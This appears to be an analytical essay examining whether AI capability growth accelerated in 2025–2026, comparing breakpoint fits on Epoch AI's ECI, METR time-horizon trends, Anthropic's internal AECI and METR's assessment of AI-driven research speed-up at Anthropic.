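In early 2026, some forecasters expected the fast growth in time horizons since 2024 to be temporary. They reasoned that companies had increased reinforcement learning very quickly from almost nothing, which was possible only while it took up a small part of their computing budget. Ord argued similarly, expecting further increases on that scale to become impractical soon.

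Suppose a company's total training compute grows fourfold a year, while the part used for reinforcement learning starts at 0.5% of the total and grows twentyfold a year. Reinforcement learning's share rises to 2.5% after one year, 12.5% after two and 62.5% after three. A fourth year at that pace would require more than three times the company's entire training compute, so reinforcement learning can then grow only about as fast as the total. If each doubling of reinforcement learning compute adds the same number of points to a capability index, the yearly gain from it falls by more than half.

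Scores up to the summer of 2026 did not show such a slowdown. In Epoch AI's table, the frontier gained 12.4 points in the year from o1 to GPT-5.2 Pro, and another 7.4 in the next six months, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. No model beat Fable 5 in the nine weeks between its release and the last one in the table. Claude Opus 5 came closest, scoring 161.6 in July, when the trend was about 163.7. But o1 and GPT-4 both kept the lead for longer than nine weeks, and 161.6 is inside the 90% prediction interval, though only about a point above its lower end.

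METR found that capabilities inside Anthropic had advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025 (interval 1.3 to 3 times), according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR attributes most of the increase to AI's contribution to AI research. The estimate depends partly on unreleased models. thezvi concedes that the public models alone would fit an unchanged pace with a one-time jump, though that would not be a slowdown either.

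The forecasters may still have been right that the gains from scaling up reinforcement learning would shrink. OpenAI's base models began to improve quickly again in February 2026, just when that slowdown was expected, and their improvement could have offset it, leaving a fairly straight line on the index. Checking this would require data on how much compute each company uses for reinforcement learning, along with scores for the same base model at several levels of that training.

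## Whether agentic models form a third phase

The public ECI shows no obvious change in trend from the first agentic models. Epoch AI describes the 13 records from o1-mini in September 2024 to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a single straight line, rising 14 points a year. Claude Opus 4 came out in the middle of that period, and agents were widely used at work before it ended. But a straight line can fit well even when the trend bends modestly, so the records need a closer test.

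### Three possible dates for a bend

The earlier search for a bend had to pay a price for trying thousands of dates. For agentic models, three dates suggest themselves without a search. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, METR found faster progress at Anthropic from October 2025, and Dominski and colleagues date the wide use of agents at work to January 2026. Here are the results of fitting a bent line to Epoch AI's 13 records with the bend fixed at each date:

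| Date of the bend | Points per year before | Points per year after | Slope ratio | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | 13.1 | 14.7 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 1 Oct 2025 | 12.5 | 16.9 | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| 1 Jan 2026 | 13.1 | 18.8 | 1.4 | 3.6 |

With 13 records and a date fixed in advance, the F statistic must exceed about 5.0 to be significant at the 5% level, and it doesn't for any of the three dates. The pace was almost the same before and after the release of Claude Opus 4. The later dates fit better, but not well enough to rule out a straight line.

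This result depends heavily on starting the series with o1-mini. The full o1 scored 6 points more 96 days later, which makes the first part of the series steep. If the series starts with o1 instead, the frontier gains 10.3 points a year before October 2025 and 17.8 after it. The slope ratio rises to 1.7 and F rises to 13, above the 1% threshold of about 10.6.

One could reasonably start with o1, because the September models were an early and partial release of a new method. But dropping the first point after seeing the scores lets the analyst choose the result. Scores from the summer of 2026 are also some evidence against the steeper line. At 17.8 points a year, the record should have reached about 166 by 13 August, when Epoch AI's table ends, but it was still 162.5, set by Fable 5.

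OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra later set a new ECI record, according to MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks*. A new record alone doesn't show faster progress, because a model only had to beat 162.5 to set one, while Epoch AI's line had passed 166 by late September. By early November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, the line stood at about 168, with a 90% prediction interval from about 164 to 174. Even if the pace had doubled on the day Fable 5 came out, the frontier would have taken about five months, until early November, to reach the upper end of that interval.

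GPT-6 Astra's results also show how hard it is to credit an agentic score to the model alone. On ARC-AGI-3, MindStudio reports that it scored 62.7% with the test's standard interface and 99.9% with different scaffolding. The difference of 37 percentage points is larger than the 30.2% score that set the record in July.

### Time horizons still grow tenfold a year

The ECI includes many tests that require no tools and little planning, so a change confined to long tasks might be easier to see in another measure. The agentic axis of the four-axis index is poorly suited to detecting a change of pace because it assumes steady gains, even though it seems the obvious place to look.

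Time horizons don't depend on that assumption. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that horizons on largely software tasks double about every 3.6 months. Public models reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers, and usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation. These results look stronger than those on the agentic axis, where the best models had only just reached the level of a skilled generalist that summer, but that axis also draws on tests such as the Remote Labor Index, which consists of real freelance projects. Models do worse when a client has to accept the finished work than when a program can check it.

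A doubling every 3.6 months is a tenfold increase each year. The essay *METR Time Horizons: Now 10x/Year* calculated the same rate in early 2026, up from about threefold per year before 2024. It forecast a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, but by November 2026 growth had neither slowed nor noticeably sped up. On this measure, agentic models continued the fast growth that began around the time of the first reasoning models, rather than starting a faster phase.

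The 27 hours in November and the 12 hours that METR measured for Claude Opus 4.6 in February come from different sets of tasks, and METR's new set is harder. Comparing the two figures directly would give barely more than one doubling in nine months and make progress look much slower.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated METR's calculation while allowing for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28–47%. A consistent error in these task times, as large as the typical difference between people, would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

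An error that affects every task equally shifts all the horizons together but does not change the doubling time. However, ErnestScribbler points out that if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, those tasks would look too short compared with the easy ones, and the true growth would be faster than METR's chart shows. Testing this requires data on individual testers that METR has not published.

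### A slope ratio of 1.86 or 4.28

The best evidence for a third phase comes from the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the index. According to hugobowne's *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic introduced it in its evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview. In the model's April 2026 system card, a report on its abilities and risks, Anthropic fitted a line in two pieces and compared their slopes. Depending on where Anthropic put the breakpoint, progress was 1.86 or 4.28 times as fast after it as before.

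Such different answers are normal when the later piece rests on very few models. The essay *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos* drew a comment that quotes some useful figures from Anthropic. A line through eight models rose by 13.6 AECI points a year, and Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above it. Suppose that Mythos Preview is the only model after the bend, and that the new line must start from the old one and reach its score. Then the pace after the bend is

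13.6 + 5.8 / L

where L is the time in years from the bend to the model.

| Time from bend to model | Points per year after the bend | Slope ratio | Slope ratio if the model scored 2 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 19.4 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 6 months | 25.2 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| 3 months | 36.8 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| 6 weeks | 64.0 | 4.7 | 3.4 |

The same 5.8-point gain produces a ratio of 1.4 or 4.7 depending on when the bend occurs, because a later bend leaves less time for the gain. Anthropic's two published ratios lie within this range, although its fit used more than one late model.

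A few more models would still leave the new pace very uncertain. With random errors of 2 points per model, the slope through seven models released every three months has a standard error of about 1.5 points a year. For three models released every two months, it is about 8.5 points a year. An analyst could therefore estimate the old pace much more precisely than the new one, and most of the uncertainty in their ratio would come from the late segment.

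### A larger model or a faster company

In the system card, Anthropic credited the gains it could identify to research its staff did without much help from AI. It gave few details, so outsiders could not tell whether the research had produced a single advance that would raise scores once or a better way of working that would keep raising them.

In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd considers several less dramatic explanations for the jump: a fluke, Anthropic catching up with its rivals, or a one-off increase in training compute. A much larger model should score higher, but Anthropic cannot keep scaling up that much every few months.

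Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released in the same month, supports the idea of a one-off gain from size. It scored 1.0 point above the old line, according to the same comment on *over eight months of progress in two analyzing the mythos*. If all of Anthropic's work had sped up, Opus should have benefited too. The commenter suspects that AECI scores rise steadily with time and with the logarithm of model size. On that view, a company that adds a bigger model to its range gets one jump, and then each size improves at the usual rate.

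However, Anthropic may have trained Opus 4.7 partly on answers from Mythos (a technique called distillation), and the commenter concedes that, if so, Mythos may have kept Opus on trend. The commenter also wonders whether a lack of good training data would keep the next Opus from improving. But in Epoch AI's table, Opus 5 scored 161.6 in July, nearly 4 points more than Opus 4.8 had two months earlier. That put it close to Fable 5, which belongs to the tier above.

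Catching up explains part of Anthropic's recent pace on the public index. At the end of September 2025, its best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 146.9, about 3 points behind GPT-5. Eight months later, Fable 5 became the first Anthropic model to hold the overall record since Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Anthropic's best score rose by 15.6 points over that period and the frontier by 12.5, so a fifth of the company's gain came from closing the gap.

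Todd describes a similar effect in revenue. The combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- or fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold. Because Anthropic was becoming a larger share of the total, total growth could speed up even if neither company's did. The capability frontier can accelerate for the same reason, when a developer that is improving faster overtakes one that is improving more slowly.

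Anthropic's scores on the public ECI have risen faster since Claude Opus 4.5, but almost entirely because of one model, Fable 5. The company's seven record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus to Sonnet 4.5 gained 13.2 points a year, and the five from Claude Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 gained 18.5. Without Fable 5, the later rate is 14.3. Up to June 2026, the public scores fit a steady pace with a jump at Fable 5, the largest model, about as well as they fit an acceleration.

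The choice of benchmarks could also make the AECI rise faster than the public index, because developers fix the weaknesses they find in internal tests. The two indices can't be compared directly on Mythos Preview, the model that started the argument, because Epoch AI's table has no score for it.

### Where a jump and a faster pace part ways

Distinguishing a one-time jump from a faster pace requires more models, and by the autumn Anthropic had several unreleased ones. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at the company, where they had access to these models' benchmark scores and data on training compute, and could interview about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

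The April figures show why the unreleased models matter so much. The comparison starts in October 2025 and covers three cases: the old pace of 13.6 points a year, the old pace plus a single jump of 5.8 points at Mythos Preview, and 1.9 times the old pace throughout.

| Points gained since October 2025 | April 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 6.8 | 13.6 |
| Old pace with one jump | 12.6 | 19.4 |
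| 1.9 times the old pace | 12.9 | 25.8 |

A jump and a faster pace predict almost the same score for April, so Mythos Preview could not have settled the question. Six months later, the two predictions differ by more than 6 points. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models from this period by codename. Anthropic finished training Model 2 in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October.

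These models' scores fit the faster pace better. The system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 had reported a ratio of 1.7, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. A single jump in April no longer explains the scores well. But thezvi's view that the unreleased models rule out a single step at Mythos is a little too strong, because several jumps in a row would look the same as a steeper line, and three models in about four months still cover only a short stretch of the trend.

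If an analyst dated the older models by release and the three new ones by the end of training, a typical three-month delay between training and release would add about 3.4 points of false progress. That is more than half of the gap between the two explanations in October.

The ratio also depends on choices unrelated to secret models. METR's own alternatives gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). With models from all developers included, the ratio was 1.4. To explain this lower number, METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. The bent line through the public ECI records gives similar ratios for a bend in October 2025, 1.3 with o1-mini and 1.7 without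 it.

The range of 1.3 to 3 in METR's overall judgement is wider than its confidence interval. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that members of METR's team disagreed with each other. They had not expected this answer. They reasoned that research gets harder as the easy ideas run out, and that progress depends on growth in compute, so a marked acceleration would require some other input to grow remarkably fast.

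### Evidence that outsiders cannot check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages. Anthropic had the right to remove anything not yet public, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR says the public has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. It also says that much of the removed evidence has several plausible interpretations, so full publication might not have ended the disagreement.

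Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that explaining what is driving the speed-up would reveal commercially sensitive information and help other developers go faster. Both points are plausible, but the redactions still leave the AECI estimate as the main public support for a claim that METR bases on much more evidence. Outsiders can't judge whether the rest of that evidence strengthens or weakens the claim.

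METR's published estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which have clear instructions and results that can be checked. The AECI consists mostly of such tasks, which METR lists as one reason its estimate could be too high. Others include causes other than AI and the possibility that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 was unusually slow. METR says the estimate could also be too low, because some growth rates had risen further in the most recent data and the AECI has at times grown less than the models' effect on real work.

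Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that real work shows slower progress than benchmarks do. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their internal use of AI, Naam finds that models complete much shorter tasks there than benchmarks suggest. The length of task that models could handle at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. These findings are a good reason not to assume that a faster-rising index means equally faster progress at everything, but they are weak evidence about whether the index itself sped up. Naam also uses hardly any data from Anthropic, the company with the strongest evidence of acceleration.

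### Agents as products and agents as researchers

"An agentic phase" can mean two different things, which should show up differently in the data. Agentic training may have made models better at the tasks in the index. Or developers may be using agents to do research, which improves every kind of model faster, including models that don't use tools.

| | Agentic training | Agents used for research |
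|---|---|---|
| Scores that rise first | Long tasks with tools | Whatever the researchers are working on, including pretraining |
| Start | The release of the first models with this training | The date when staff begin to use capable agents, often before release |
| Developers affected | All those that adopt the method | Mainly those with the best internal models and the computing power to run many copies |
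| Later course | Slower gains once the easy ones are gone | Further acceleration, if better agents do more of the research |

The timing fits the explanation that agents sped up research better than the explanation that agentic training improved the models. The public ECI shows almost no bend at the release of Claude Opus 4, and any acceleration comes several months later. Anthropic's ratio of 1.9 is also higher than the 1.4 for all developers together, which would be expected if Anthropic's own agents were helping its research. But catching up with rivals would produce the same difference. Developers have also kept adding agentic training since Opus 4, so the effect of that training could have appeared gradually.

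METR has more direct evidence and, according to Bot Mutiny, guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of Anthropic's current acceleration, though it stresses how uncertain that share is. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old one. thezvi notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, so METR's estimate is well above at least one careful forecast.

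The share has probably grown over time. METR believes that other causes played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, which agrees with Anthropic's statement in April that people had made the advances behind Mythos Preview. If so, the pace first rose for other reasons and AI later became the main reason it stayed high or rose further, so even Anthropic's data do not show a single phase with one cause. Another METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), gives a rough date for that change. METR thinks it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

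Anthropic's staff report much larger effects. In informal polls, users of its best internal model put their productivity at about 12 times what it would have been without AI, which The Indian Express says is double their estimate for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Infobae reports that METR considers the polls very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and because one person's faster work doesn't speed up the whole company equally. The figures could be consistent if the 12-fold gain applies to only part of the work. If AI makes 55% of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the other 45% unchanged, the total time falls to 0.45 + 0.55 / 12, or about half, and the overall pace only doubles. The unchanged work could include waiting for experiments to finish, which faster programming doesn't shorten.

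Faster growth in compute is the main rival explanation, but METR is confident that it did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, also emphasizes algorithms over compute. He wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have been the main source of growth in capabilities in recent years. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, and public estimates of their compute have typically been too high. This weakens the idea that very large training runs explain the whole rise, though a model such as Mythos Preview could have exceeded that figure. But Kaplan also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, since researchers need it to test their algorithms.

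Kaplan's account does not distinguish between the two meanings of an agentic phase, because better algorithms could come from people or from agents, and they include agentic training itself. The rapid improvement in OpenAI's base models since February 2026 is more helpful for distinguishing them, because it cannot be a direct effect of agentic training. The improvement is consistent with faster research, although OpenAI credits AI with only a small part of it.

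Staff told METR that at Anthropic, too, people still lead the research and use AI to do it faster, and that AI makes few contributions entirely on its own. METR saw signs that this would soon change, and found no limit in algorithms, compute or data that would clearly stop progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in that last finding, because its view of the possible limits changed several times during the eleven weeks.
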